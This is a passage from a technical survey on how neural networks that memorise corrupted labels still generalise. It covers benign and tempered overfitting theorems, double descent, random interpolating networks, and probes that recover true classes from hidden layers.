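The bias comes from the shape of the loss. An example with score $m$ affects the weight update in proportion to $1/(1+e^m)$, so a score of 5 has about 150 times the effect of a score of 10. Late in training, the examples closest to the boundary therefore determine its direction. Convergence can be very slow. The distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks as $1/\log T$ after $T$ steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. However, Vardi cites a proof that good generalisation can come much sooner.

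The result for deep networks is weaker. It covers networks in which multiplying all parameters by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $\alpha$. These include ReLU networks without skip connections and with no bias terms after the first hidden layer, but not residual networks. If such a network reaches a low enough loss, the direction of its parameters approaches a stationary point of the same problem, which may not be the best solution.

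A preference for large margins does not by itself protect against wrong labels, because the margin constraints apply to mislabelled examples too. A cat labelled "dog" has to lie on the dog side of the boundary, at least as far from it as the closest real dog. The large-margin solution can predict the true classes of new examples only if the data allow it to fit the wrong labels without changing its predictions elsewhere.

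### Storing a wrong label where new inputs rarely reach

With high-dimensional data, a classifier can fit wrong labels while hardly changing its predictions on new examples. Suppose each photograph consists of a pattern shared by its class plus its own random details, spread over $d$ dimensions. A linear classifier can fit a mislabelled cat by adding a multiple of that photograph's details to its weights. This can change the prediction for that photograph because the added weights align exactly with its details. When $d$ is large, a new photograph's details are almost perpendicular to the added weights, so its score hardly changes.

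The typical overlap between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is $1/\sqrt d$. In 10,000 dimensions, a stored exception therefore changes the score of a new photograph by about 1% as much as it changes its own score. The effects of 100 stored examples are as likely to cancel as to add, so their combined effect is about 10%. In 100 dimensions, it would be about 100%, enough to overwhelm a weak class pattern. Storing exceptions does little harm to predictions on new photographs only if $\sqrt{n/d}$, where $n$ is the number of stored examples, is small compared with the strength of the class pattern.

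### A sharp boundary in a two-layer network

In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a theorem for networks trained by gradient descent. As in Huang and colleagues' model, each input has a signal patch $y\mu$, where $y=\pm1$ is the true class, and a patch $\xi$ of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_p$ in each of $d$ dimensions, but here the listed label differs from $y$ with probability $p$. The network applies every filter to both patches, and half of the filters contribute to each class's score.

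Each gradient step adds multiples of the training patches to the filters. A filter that votes for class $j=\pm1$ therefore always has the form

$$w = w_0 + j\gamma\,\frac{\mu}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i\,\frac{\xi_i}{\lVert\xi_i\rVert^2}.$$

Here $w_0$ is the starting value, $\gamma$ measures how far the filter has learned the signal, and $\rho_i$ measures how far it has memorised example $i$. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced this split for correct labels and a smoother activation function. In that setting, a network with a strong enough signal fits the training set with almost no memorisation. To fit flipped labels, the network has to memorise, because the signal patch of a mislabelled example contradicts its training label.

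Kou and colleagues prove that signal learning stays roughly proportional to total memorisation throughout training:

$$\gamma \approx \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\sigma_p^2 d}\sum_i \rho_i,$$

where the sum covers the positive $\rho_i$. This ratio leads to the condition for benign overfitting by a rough calculation. To fit its labels, the network needs a $\rho_i$ of around 1 for each example, so the signal adds about $n\lVert\mu\rVert^2/(\sigma_p^2d)$ to the score of a new input. The stored noise patches add a random amount of about $\sqrt{n/d}$. The signal is larger when $n\lVert\mu\rVert^4$ is larger than $\sigma_p^4 d$.

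The theorem makes this precise. With high probability, the training loss falls to any chosen level above zero, and the error on noisy test labels is

- at most $p+\exp\!\big(-n\lVert\mu\rVert^4/(C_2\sigma_p^4d)\big)$ if $n\lVert\mu\rVert^4 \ge C_1\sigma_p^4d$,
- at least $p+0.1$ if $n\lVert\mu\rVert^4 \le C_3\sigma_p^4d$,

where $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ are constants. Even a perfect classifier has an error of $p$ on noisy labels, so the upper case is benign. In the harmful case, clean test error is at least 10%. Apart from the constants, the same quantity decides both cases, which is why Kou and colleagues call the transition sharp. Doubling the length of the signal has the same effect on it as 16 times as many examples.

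Benign overfitting in this model does not require the network to fit correct labels first. For correct labels to come first, $n\lVert\mu\rVert^2/(\sigma_p^2d)$ has to be well above 1, but the theorem requires it to be small. With 1,000 examples, 10 million dimensions, $\sigma_p=1$ and a signal of length 20, it is only 0.04, while $n\lVert\mu\rVert^4/(\sigma_p^4d)$ is 16. The loss then falls at a similar rate on correct and wrong labels, and the signal builds up because more examples strengthen it than weaken it.

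### How much label flipping the theorem allows

The data model allows any flip rate $p$ below 50%, but the theorem requires $p\le 1/C$ for a large, unspecified constant $C$. The proof shows that no example's influence on the weight updates is ever more than a constant factor larger than any other's. Correctly labelled examples therefore have more total influence than mislabelled ones if they outnumber them by more than this factor.

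That worst-case argument probably requires a far lower flip rate than necessary. In one simulation, the scores of different training examples differed by up to 6, which allows their pushes to differ by a factor of $e^6$ (about 400). If the wrong labels always had the stronger push, the argument would hold only for flip rates below about 0.25%. But with 10% of labels flipped, 20 training examples, 100 dimensions and a signal of length 5, the test error fell to the optimal 10% while the training loss approached zero. These settings also lie outside the theorem, which requires $d$ to be much larger than $n^2$ (400 here).

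The theorem would not cover heavy corruption even if its constant allowed more noise, because most labels are correct when there are two classes and the flip rate is below 50%. It also does not cover symmetric noise with many classes.

### What real networks do

Mallinar and colleagues trained a wide residual network on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, animals against vehicles, until it fit every training label. They measured clean test error at different flip rates and training-set sizes. The error rose with the flip rate and settled above zero as the training set grew. The ten-class version gave the same result, so the overfitting is tempered in both cases.

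The same happened on a much easier task, where the inputs were points on a sphere in ten dimensions and all had the same true label. A three-layer network that fit slightly noisy labels exactly did not learn the constant label, even with a large training set.

On images of the digits 0 and 1 from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, residual networks stopped early approached zero error as the dataset grew, even with considerable label noise. When networks were trained to interpolation, their error instead approached a roughly linear function of the flip rate. Across the classification experiments, the slope was close to one, so each additional percentage point of wrong labels added about one point of clean test error.

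The same pattern holds at higher corruption rates on ten-class CIFAR-10. In Li and colleagues' comparison of architectures, ResNet-18's clean test error after memorisation rose from 15.6% at 20% corruption to 82.8% at 90%, and stayed within four percentage points of the share of wrong labels. Overfitting is therefore not benign at any of these rates. At 80% and 90% corruption it still counts as tempered because the error is below the 90% expected from random guessing, but the network is of little practical use.

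### Why the theorems and the measurements disagree

Mallinar and colleagues point out that most theorems on benign overfitting assume more dimensions than examples. Kou and colleagues' theorem requires the dimension $d$ to be larger than $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of examples. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, $d$ would have to be more than 2.5 billion, but each image has only 3,072 dimensions. Adding examples to a real dataset doesn't change its dimension, so it moves the data further from meeting the theorem's conditions.

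Mallinar and colleagues analysed how dimension matters for kernel regression, which also describes extremely wide networks. A kernel's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ measure how readily it fits each of a series of increasingly complicated functions. If they fall as $\lambda_i = i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$, and there is no explicit regularisation, the squared error on noisy test labels approaches

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathcal{E}_n = \alpha\,\sigma^2,$$

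where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise. The lowest possible value is $\sigma^2$, so interpolation costs an extra $(\alpha-1)\sigma^2$. For very wide ReLU networks and data of dimension $d$, $\alpha$ is $(d+1)/d$ and the extra error is $\sigma^2/d$. That is 10% of the noise variance in ten dimensions and 1% in 100, so overfitting is tempered but becomes milder as the dimension rises.

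A Gaussian kernel, whose eigenvalues fall faster than any power of $i$, overfits catastrophically. Adding a fixed penalty on large solutions makes the fit benign. The formula relies on approximations from statistical physics, but it matched the simulations well. The formula applies to regression, and the slopes near one suggest classification networks are more sensitive to noise.

Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, proved a related result for linear classifiers when the number of dimensions is a fixed multiple $r$ of the number of examples. The data form two Gaussian clusters with well-separated centres. With correct labels, the maximum-margin classifier's error tends to zero as the dataset grows. If a fraction $\rho$ of labels is flipped, its clean error always stays above

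$$\min\left\{\Phi(-2),\; \frac{\rho}{c\,r}\,e^{-c\,r/\rho}\right\},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\Phi(-2)$ is about 2.3%. The theorem therefore rules out benign overfitting, but guarantees only a small amount of damage. The lower bound falls as $r$ rises, in line with the idea that additional dimensions make exceptions cheaper to store. On the same noisy data, a classifier stopped at the right time has an error that tends to zero.

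Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, show that overfitting by maximum-margin classifiers is benign under much weaker assumptions about the inputs than earlier proofs needed. They describe the case with wrong labels as poorly understood before their work.

### Results for transformers

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) credits several studies from 2024 with finding a boundary between benign and harmful overfitting in vision transformers. In *Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (2025), Zhang, Wu and colleagues added flipped labels to a model of this kind. Their transformer has one attention layer and one linear layer, and each input consists of a signal token and a noise token. With the same signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) as in Huang and colleagues' analysis, overfitting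 is benign when $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is large enough and harmful when it is small. During training, attention shifts towards the signal token in the benign case and towards the noise in the harmful case.

The theorem allows any flip rate below 50%, a looser condition than Kou and colleagues'. However, the paper's formal definition of the data makes the signal token follow the listed label, even when that label is wrong. Taken literally, this removes the conflict between the signal and wrong labels. The proof makes sense as a result about label noise only if the signal follows the true class. The experiments used synthetic data with flip rates from 0.1% to 20%. With more flips, benign overfitting required a higher $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$.

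*Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) studies label noise in a transformer's prompt. The prompt contained labelled examples, 20% of them with flipped labels, and the transformer had to classify a further input. It could often reproduce the flipped labels and still classify the new input correctly. The network read these labels from its input and did not store them in its weights, so the result is weak evidence about training on a corrupted dataset.

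The theory is less developed for deeper networks. Kou and colleagues left deep ReLU networks to future work, and Vardi describes the implicit bias of residual networks as not well understood. The tempered overfitting that Mallinar and colleagues found in their experiments is therefore more relevant evidence about the networks people use on images.

### Double descent and wider networks

Making a network larger can reduce the damage from wrong labels. As network size grows, test error often falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The peak is near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network can just fit every training label. Few solutions are available at that size, so fitting a few wrong labels may distort the network's predictions widely. A larger network can fit the same labels in many ways, and the bias of gradient descent influences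 which solution it finds. According to *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025), earlier experiments found that double descent is strongest with noisy labels and that more noise makes the peak higher.

Wen and colleagues trained 16-layer residual networks for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels flipped, making the layers up to four times as wide. Accuracy at the best epoch hardly changed with width, but final accuracy rose, most steeply among the narrower networks. Extra width therefore reduced the accuracy lost to memorisation but did not improve what the networks learned before memorisation began. In separate runs with an 18-layer network and flip rates from 10% to 60%, accuracy rose and then dropped sharply, and the drop was steeper with more noise. Wen and colleagues did not test whether extra width helps at flip rates above 20%.

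Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, found that extra width can also do harm. With enough label noise, test loss rose again in the widest networks, so that networks of intermediate width did best. They call this the final ascent, and explain it with a simple regression model in which only the last layer is trained:

$$\text{test error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}_{\text{clean}} + \text{variance}_{\text{noise}}.$$

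As width grows, the bias falls, and the clean variance rises and then falls. The variance from label noise keeps rising towards a limit proportional to $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $n$ is the number of training examples. With a lot of noise or little data, this increase is larger than the reductions in the other two terms.

Stronger regularisation made the final ascent more visible. In the regression model, a fixed weight penalty limits the effect of noise in narrow networks but becomes less effective as width grows. On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, test loss followed the usual double descent at a weight penalty of 0.0005 but showed a final ascent at 0.001. Early-learning regularisation had a similar effect, with a final ascent at 40% symmetric noise on the full dataset.

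More data weakened the final ascent. At 60% noise on MNIST, it appeared when the networks trained on a twentieth of the images but not when they trained on half. At 40% noise on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, it appeared with asymmetric noise but not with symmetric noise. Removing a random share of the weights before training also helped at high noise levels, and the best results came from wide networks with few trainable weights. Most of these measurements are of test loss, which can rise because a network becomes overconfident even if its accuracy does not fall.

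Width appears more helpful in modular arithmetic. Liu and Lu varied the hidden layer of their network from 17 to 4,097 units and found double descent with several optimisers, activation functions and arithmetic tasks. Beyond the interpolation threshold, wider ReLU networks generalised better, with no final ascent in the range tested, but width did not fix the networks' outputs when 80% of labels were wrong. Stronger weight decay moved the threshold to larger widths, because a more constrained network needs more units to fit the same wrong labels. Networks with quadratic activations or GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, stopped improving at a certain width. Liu and Lu suggest that the symmetry of these functions limits how a network can store exceptions without disturbing the rule.

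## Random interpolating networks: generalisation without gradient descent

Several explanations of how interpolating networks generalise depend on gradient descent, which favours large margins or flat solutions among the parameter settings that fit the labels. A random interpolator is a network drawn uniformly from all parameter settings that fit the training labels, without using gradient descent. If random interpolators also predict the true classes of new examples, at least part of the bias must come from the architecture. They can only help to explain accuracy after interpolation, not the effect of early stopping, because they have no training history.

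### The volume argument

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) analyses a procedure called guess and check, which draws all the parameters at random and repeats until a network fits every training label. Suppose the labels are correct, and let $p$ be the probability that a single draw computes the true rule. Such a network fits any training set. A network with an error above $\delta$ fits $n$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\delta)^n \le e^{-\delta n}$. Among the networks that fit, the expected ratio of bad ones to perfect ones is therefore at most

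$$\frac{e^{-\delta n}}{p},$$

which is tiny once $n$ is well above $\ln(1/p)/\delta$. The number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of $p$, so $p$ itself can be extremely small.

A large network can compute the same function as a small one in a vast number of ways, which makes $p$ larger than it would otherwise be. Suppose two successive layers of 1,000 neurons are connected by a million weights, each 0 or 1. Each neuron multiplies its weighted input by a scale of −1, 0 or 1, adds a whole-number bias, and outputs 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise. A random draw produces any particular set of these weights with probability $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$.

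But suppose the rule needs only ten neurons in each layer. If the other 1,980 neurons always output 0, only the 100 weights between the two groups of ten matter. A neuron always outputs 0 if its scale is 0 and its bias is not positive, which happens in one draw out of six. The probability that all 1,980 always output 0 and the 100 weights are right is about $2^{-5{,}200}$. If these layers were the whole network, about 36,000 examples would bring the error down to around 10%, even though they have a million weights.

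### Random networks that fit flipped labels

Wrong labels break this argument, because the small network that computes the true rule no longer fits the training set. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, extend it to noisy labels for networks with binary weights and two classes. They assume that a small network computes the true label of every input and that each training label flips independently with probability $\varepsilon < 1/2$. Their proof adds a second small network that outputs 1 on the mislabelled training examples and 0 on the others. Reversing the first network's answer wherever the second outputs 1 reproduces every training label. As before, a larger network can contain this combination in a vast number of ways.

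The second network has to be small too. Listing 1,000 mislabelled inputs of 100 bits each would take 100,000 bits. Harel and colleagues instead use a generator that expands a short seed into a pseudorandom pattern of zeros and ones over all possible inputs, and they prove that some seed gives the right value on every training input. For $N$ examples, this takes about $N H(\varepsilon)$ binary weights, plus lower-order terms, where

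$$H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon).$$

With 10,000 examples and 10% of labels flipped, the main term is about 4,700 weights.

The saving has a cost, because the pattern also reverses correct answers on new inputs. A rough calculation shows how often. If the pattern reverses a random fraction $c$ of all inputs, it matches the training errors with probability

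$$\big[c^{\varepsilon}(1-c)^{1-\varepsilon}\big]^N,$$

which is largest at $c = \varepsilon$. With 100 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a pattern with $c = 0.1$ is about two million times as likely to fit as one with $c = 0.01$. Most networks that fit should therefore disagree with the true rule on new inputs about as often as the training labels do.

Harel and colleagues prove that, as the training set grows, a random interpolator's expected error against noisy test labels approaches $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the label flip rate. With two classes, a classifier with error $c$ on clean labels has an error of $c(1-\varepsilon) + (1-c)\varepsilon$ on noisy ones, so this limit corresponds to a clean error of $\varepsilon$. At a flip rate of 10%, the noisy error is 18% and the clean error is 10%. At 40%, the noisy error is 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing,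 but the network still predicts the true class of 60% of new examples.

When the classes do not overlap, random interpolators have the same limits as a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies a single label, so they gain nothing from averaging over many labels. Their overfitting is tempered, and each extra percentage point of wrong labels lowers clean accuracy by one point, close to what Mallinar and colleagues measured in trained networks. The smallest network that fits the labels has the same limit, so a preference for few weights does not make overfitting benign either.

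The guarantee is weaker if the flips can depend arbitrarily on the input. The noisy error is then at most about $1-2^{-H(\varepsilon)}$, which is 28% at a flip rate of 10% and 49% at 40%. Clean error can exceed noisy error by up to $\varepsilon$, so this limits clean error to about 38% at a flip rate of 10% and gives no useful limit at 40%.

The theorem also requires at least 16 layers, each wider than $N^{3/4}$. For 50,000 examples, $N^{3/4}$ is about 3,300, so the network would have roughly as many neurons as examples. The theorem's margin of error, of order $\sqrt{(\text{neurons}/N)\times\log(\text{width})}$, would then be too large for the result to be informative. The theorem also does not cover heavy corruption, because it requires $\varepsilon < 1/2$.

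### Continuous weights and adversarial errors

Ordinary networks have continuous weights, so a random draw has zero probability of copying a small network exactly. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) solves this by allowing approximate copies. It considers ReLU networks of width $W$ and depth $D$ with weights between $-M$ and $M$, drawn uniformly from those whose outputs match all the training labels to within a tolerance $\tau$. It assumes that a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can compute the true function to within $\tau/2$.

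In an approximate copy, $w$ neurons in each layer have weights close to those of the small network. The other neurons output zero because they receive only weak signals from these $w$ and have strongly negative biases. The weights leading out of them can therefore take any value. With $W = 500$ and $w = 5$, only 2,500 of the 250,000 weights between two layers have to lie in a narrow range. The copies take up enough volume only if small changes to the small network's weights barely change its output, and this robustness can weaken quickly with depth.

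With correct labels, a random interpolator's output on a new input is off by more than $\tau$ with probability at most of order $wdWD/n$, up to logarithmic factors. This bound grows linearly with $W$, whereas the number of weights grows with $W^2$.

For corrupted labels, Madhow and Wang let an adversary look at the inputs, choose up to $m$ of them and change their labels by a bounded amount. They then add a memorising component to the small network. It produces narrow bumps, each of which corrects the output at one corrupted input and is zero at the other training inputs. Spread over $D$ layers, the component needs about $m/D$ extra neurons per layer. The number of weights that have to lie in a narrow range is then about

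$$\left(w + \frac{m}{D}\right) W D = W(wD + m),$$

and dividing this by $n$ gives the new error bound, apart from a factor that is at most proportional to $d$ and logarithmic terms. The component appears only in the proof, to show that enough networks fit the labels. A random interpolator may store its exceptions quite differently.

In a network of fixed size with a fixed number of wrong labels, the bound tends to zero as the dataset grows. If a constant fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is wrong and the depth grows with $n$, the bound is of order $W\varepsilon$, again ignoring logarithmic terms and factors that depend on the small network. Since the bound is on a probability, it is uninformative once $W\varepsilon$ exceeds 1. A network of width 100 reaches this limit at 1% corruption, and at 80% corruption every network of width two or more exceeds it.

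Wide networks may do better than this bound. Its factor of $W$ comes from counting constrained weights, and Harel and colleagues' limit for independent flips has no such factor. Madhow and Wang point out that their result holds at a suitably chosen dataset size. For much larger datasets, the bound on the error grows with $\log n$. Their analysis extends the volume argument to realistic weights and to label errors that depend on the input, but only for very low corruption rates.

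### Sampling networks without gradients

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. It holds that networks that generalise well occupy far more of the parameter space than the other networks that fit the training data. They tested guess and check by repeatedly drawing the weights of LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters, uniformly between −1 and 1 until it fitted 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The method is impractical for larger training sets because guessing even 32 two-class labels at random succeeds once in 4.3 billion attempts.

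The random networks were about as accurate as networks trained by SGD when both had a similar training loss after their weights were rescaled to a standard size. Chiang and colleagues note that SGD would do much better without this matching, because most random networks have a higher loss. On larger training sets with more classes, they used two other gradient-free methods: pattern search, which changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search, which tries random changes to the best network so far. Both generalised about as well as SGD, but neither samples uniformly from the networks that fit the training data, so these results are not direct evidence for the volume hypothesis.

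Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the agreement between SGD and guess and check to a poor starting point for SGD. Starting weights between −1 and 1 give large outputs, so the gradients almost vanish as soon as the network fits its labels, and training stalls with the decision boundary close to the training examples. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD from this start averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check 82.8%. With a standard, smaller initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%. The smaller initialisation did not improve the random networks, because rescaling the weights of a layer does not change their predictions. When Peleg and Hein continued training random interpolators with SGD, almost all of them became more accurate.

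Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied larger training sets with ten classes. Their method walks randomly through networks with binary weights, favouring combinations of training and test accuracy that it has visited less often. The corrections needed to visit all combinations equally often give an estimate of how many networks have each combination. The longest run took 645 hours. For the smallest of three convolutional networks, the table compares the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training label with the average test accuracy from full-batch gradient descent.

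| Training examples | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The random networks' accuracy is well above the 10% expected by chance, which means that much of the ability to generalise does not depend on gradient descent. Gradient descent still adds 9 to 14 percentage points at 600 examples, at most about half of what it adds at 30. The gap also narrowed between 30 and 600 examples for the two other networks, though not at every step. Pakman and colleagues suggest that dataset size explains why earlier results conflicted. They cite Yang and colleagues (2026), who found that on larger datasets, typical networks with a low training loss often generalised as well as or better than networks trained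 by carefully tuned SGD.

None of these sampling experiments used corrupted labels, so the prediction that random interpolators have a clean error of $\varepsilon$ rests on theory. It agrees with Mallinar and colleagues' measurements, but those were of networks trained by gradient descent. Sampling would be even harder with corrupted labels, because networks that fit wrong labels should be rarer than those that fit correct ones.

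*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) examines "poisoned" minima, which fit the training data but generalise poorly. These minima occupied much smaller volumes than those gradient descent normally finds, which could explain why ordinary training does not end in them.

### Why random networks favour simple functions

The volume argument assumes that a small network can compute the true rule. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, describe a more general preference for simple functions. Let $P(f)$ be the probability that a network with random weights computes the function $f$, and let $K(f)$ measure how long a compressed description of $f$ is. For common networks, roughly

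$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

with constants $a$ and $b$. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows as $2^K$. If $P(f)$ falls as fast as this number grows, the two effects cancel, and simple functions as a group are about as likely as complex ones. If it falls more slowly, almost every random network computes a complex function.

Conditioning on the training set $S$ gives the distribution of random interpolators. By Bayes' rule, each function that fits has probability

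$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(S)$ is the probability that a random network fits $S$. All other functions have probability zero. Among the functions that fit, the training data therefore leave the relative probabilities unchanged.

Mingard and colleagues tested this on functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible strings of seven bits. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the strings, which leaves $2^{64}$ ways to label the rest. With starting weights of standard deviation 1, the networks generalised well when the true function was simple. With a standard deviation of 8, they generalised much worse, although the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average one. In both cases, an approximation based on Bayes' rule predicted the complexity of the functions that SGD found. This supports the view that, to a first approximation,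 SGD samples functions that fit the training data with probability proportional to $P(f)$. Mingard and colleagues accept that SGD may add useful biases of its own.

In one experiment, they also trained fully connected networks with SGD on 1,000 MNIST images with 0%, 25% or 50% of the labels corrupted, until the networks fitted every training label. Networks with a stronger initial bias towards simple functions did significantly better on clean labels, but their advantage shrank as corruption increased. A function that fits many arbitrary errors can't be simple, so a preference for simplicity helps less. The experiment supports this account of the bias, but they did not sample random interpolators or corrupt more than 50% of the labels.

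### Width and depth can change the answer

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that gradient descent is necessary in some cases and unnecessary in others. Their task is to recover an unknown matrix of low rank, meaning that a few patterns of rows and columns determine all its entries. The training data are weighted sums of its entries, without errors. The model is a product of $d$ weight matrices,

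$$A = W_d\,\sigma(W_{d-1}\cdots\sigma(W_1)\cdots),$$

where $\sigma$ is an activation function and the hidden layers have width $k$.

If $\sigma$ is linear or another odd function, guess and check's chance of a low test error approaches that of a random network that ignores the training data as the width grows. With Gaussian weights, the difference is at most of order $1/\sqrt{k}$. In a very wide network, the entries of $A$ behave like independent random numbers, so fitting the measured sums gives no information about the unmeasured ones. By contrast, an earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from a small starting point recovers the matrix in a two-layer linear version of the same problem.

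By contrast, greater depth improves generalisation. The product of many random matrices is close to a matrix of rank one, so if the unknown matrix also has rank one, random networks are already biased towards the right kind of solution. For linear networks of depth $d$ with suitably normalised weights, the probability that guess and check fails to generalise is at most of order $1/d$. Experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements showed the same contrast between width and depth. The theorem about width does not cover ReLU networks. It also fixes how closely a network must fit the data, which leaves open whether a stricter fit would help.

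Results from image experiments are less consistent. Peleg and Hein found that extra width improved networks trained by SGD but made almost no difference to random ones. Extra depth made random networks worse, and networks trained by SGD either worse or no better. Pakman and colleagues found that the wider network had higher typical accuracy in five of six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points, and that the effect of depth was mixed. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, found that depth helped typical zero-error networks on a simple task with points arranged in spirals. Depth probably helps only where it makes the true function more likely under random weights, as it does for rank-one matrices.

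The theorem about width is consistent with the volume bounds. Madhow and Wang's bound for correct labels is proportional to $W/n$, so it is informative only if the dataset grows with the width. Alexander and colleagues keep the dataset fixed while the width grows, so the volume bound eventually exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

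## Generalising structure inside networks that have memorised wrong labels

Memorising wrong labels makes a network's output less accurate, but its hidden layers may still separate the true classes. Probes on these layers often classify new examples much better than the network does. Training on the corrupted labels is not necessarily the reason, because the inputs already contain information about the classes and a probe can average out label noise by itself.

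### A probe based on angles

Ketha and Ramaswamy measured latent generalisation with a probe called the Minimum Angle Subspace Classifier (MASC). It uses the same corrupted labels as the network and leaves the network's weights unchanged. For a given hidden layer, it works in five steps:

1. Run every training image through the network and record the layer's output as a vector $h$.
2. Group these vectors by their listed labels, including the wrong ones.
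3. Add the negative of every vector to its group, which centres the group on zero.
4. Use principal component analysis to find the directions in which each group varies most, and keep enough of them to cover 99% of the variance. They span a flat subspace through the origin.
5. For a new image, measure the angle between its vector and each subspace, and predict the class with the smallest angle.

If the perpendicular unit vectors $p_{k1},\dots,p_{kr}$ span the subspace of class $k$, the angle $\theta_k$ satisfies

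$$\cos^2\theta_k = \frac{(h\cdot p_{k1})^2 + \dots + (h\cdot p_{kr})^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2}.$$

The probe therefore picks the subspace that captures most of the vector's squared length. A subspace that captures 90% is about 18° from the vector, and one that captures 80% is about 27° from it.

The table gives each network's clean test accuracy after training, then MASC's clean test accuracy on that network's best layer. The corruption rates follow the all-class convention.

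| Network and dataset | 40% corruption | 60% corruption | 80% corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 73.3% → 96.5% | 54.2% → 94.8% | 32.1% → 83.4% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 69.4% → 95.2% | 47.1% → 93.6% | 28.3% → 85.2% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 61.4% → 81.9% | 43.3% → 80.0% | 25.6% → 73.9% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 40.4% → 50.2% | 30.6% → 44.9% | 19.7% → 32.4% |
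| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 46.2% → 49.0% | 31.0% → 39.3% | 18.3% → 29.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.5% → 62.0% | 34.5% → 57.7% | 20.0% → 43.9% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 20.5% → 31.4% | 9.6% → 15.9% | 3.4% → 5.0% |

The gains are largest on the easy datasets, although relative figures can obscure this. AlexNet's improvement on CIFAR-100 at 80% corruption is 45% in relative terms but only 1.5 percentage points. Ketha and Ramaswamy chose the best layer by its test accuracy, which slightly inflates the probe's results. The convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST had not fully memorised its training labels at 80% corruption, fitting only 91.7% of them.

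Early stopping often does as well as the probe or better. It beat the probe on the fully connected MNIST network at 80% corruption, and the two were close on Fashion-MNIST. AlexNet on CIFAR-100 was an exception, where the probe beat the best epoch at corruption rates below 60%.

### How much noise the probe averages out

A probe trained on corrupted labels is a second learner, and under symmetric noise even a very simple learner can do well by pooling many labels. Nearest class mean, one of five other probes that Ketha and Ramaswamy tested, averages the hidden vectors for each listed label and assigns a new image to the class whose mean points in the most similar direction. Suppose the vectors do not depend on the noisy labels, as in an untrained network. If $m_k$ is the mean vector of true class $k$, $\bar m$ is the mean over all classes, and the classes are equally common, then the expected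 mean for listed label $k$ at corruption rate $p$ is

$$\tilde m_k = (1-p)\,m_k + p\,\bar m.$$

Label noise pulls all the class means towards the centre without changing their relative positions. At 80% corruption, the distances between them shrink to a fifth. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per class, so if two true means are one standard deviation apart, the remaining gap of 0.2 standard deviations is about 11 times its sampling error. In a network that has memorised its labels, the hidden vectors of mislabelled images depend on those labels, so the formula is only a rough guide.

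The five simpler probes were about as accurate as MASC, and none was consistently best. Nearest class mean generally did best on the convolutional networks. MASC usually beat it on the fully connected MNIST network and on AlexNet with CIFAR-100, at 20% and 40% corruption. MASC was often more accurate on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST when its subspaces covered less variance, and in several networks a single direction per class worked better than any larger subspace.

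In a follow-up paper, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) proved that MASC is a quadratic classifier, then built a linear probe to test whether a linear classifier could recover the same information. The probe keeps only the main direction of variation for each listed label, chooses its sign so that the class's average projection is positive, and predicts the class with the largest projection. It often beat MASC, especially at high corruption rates, though not in the early layers of ResNet-18.

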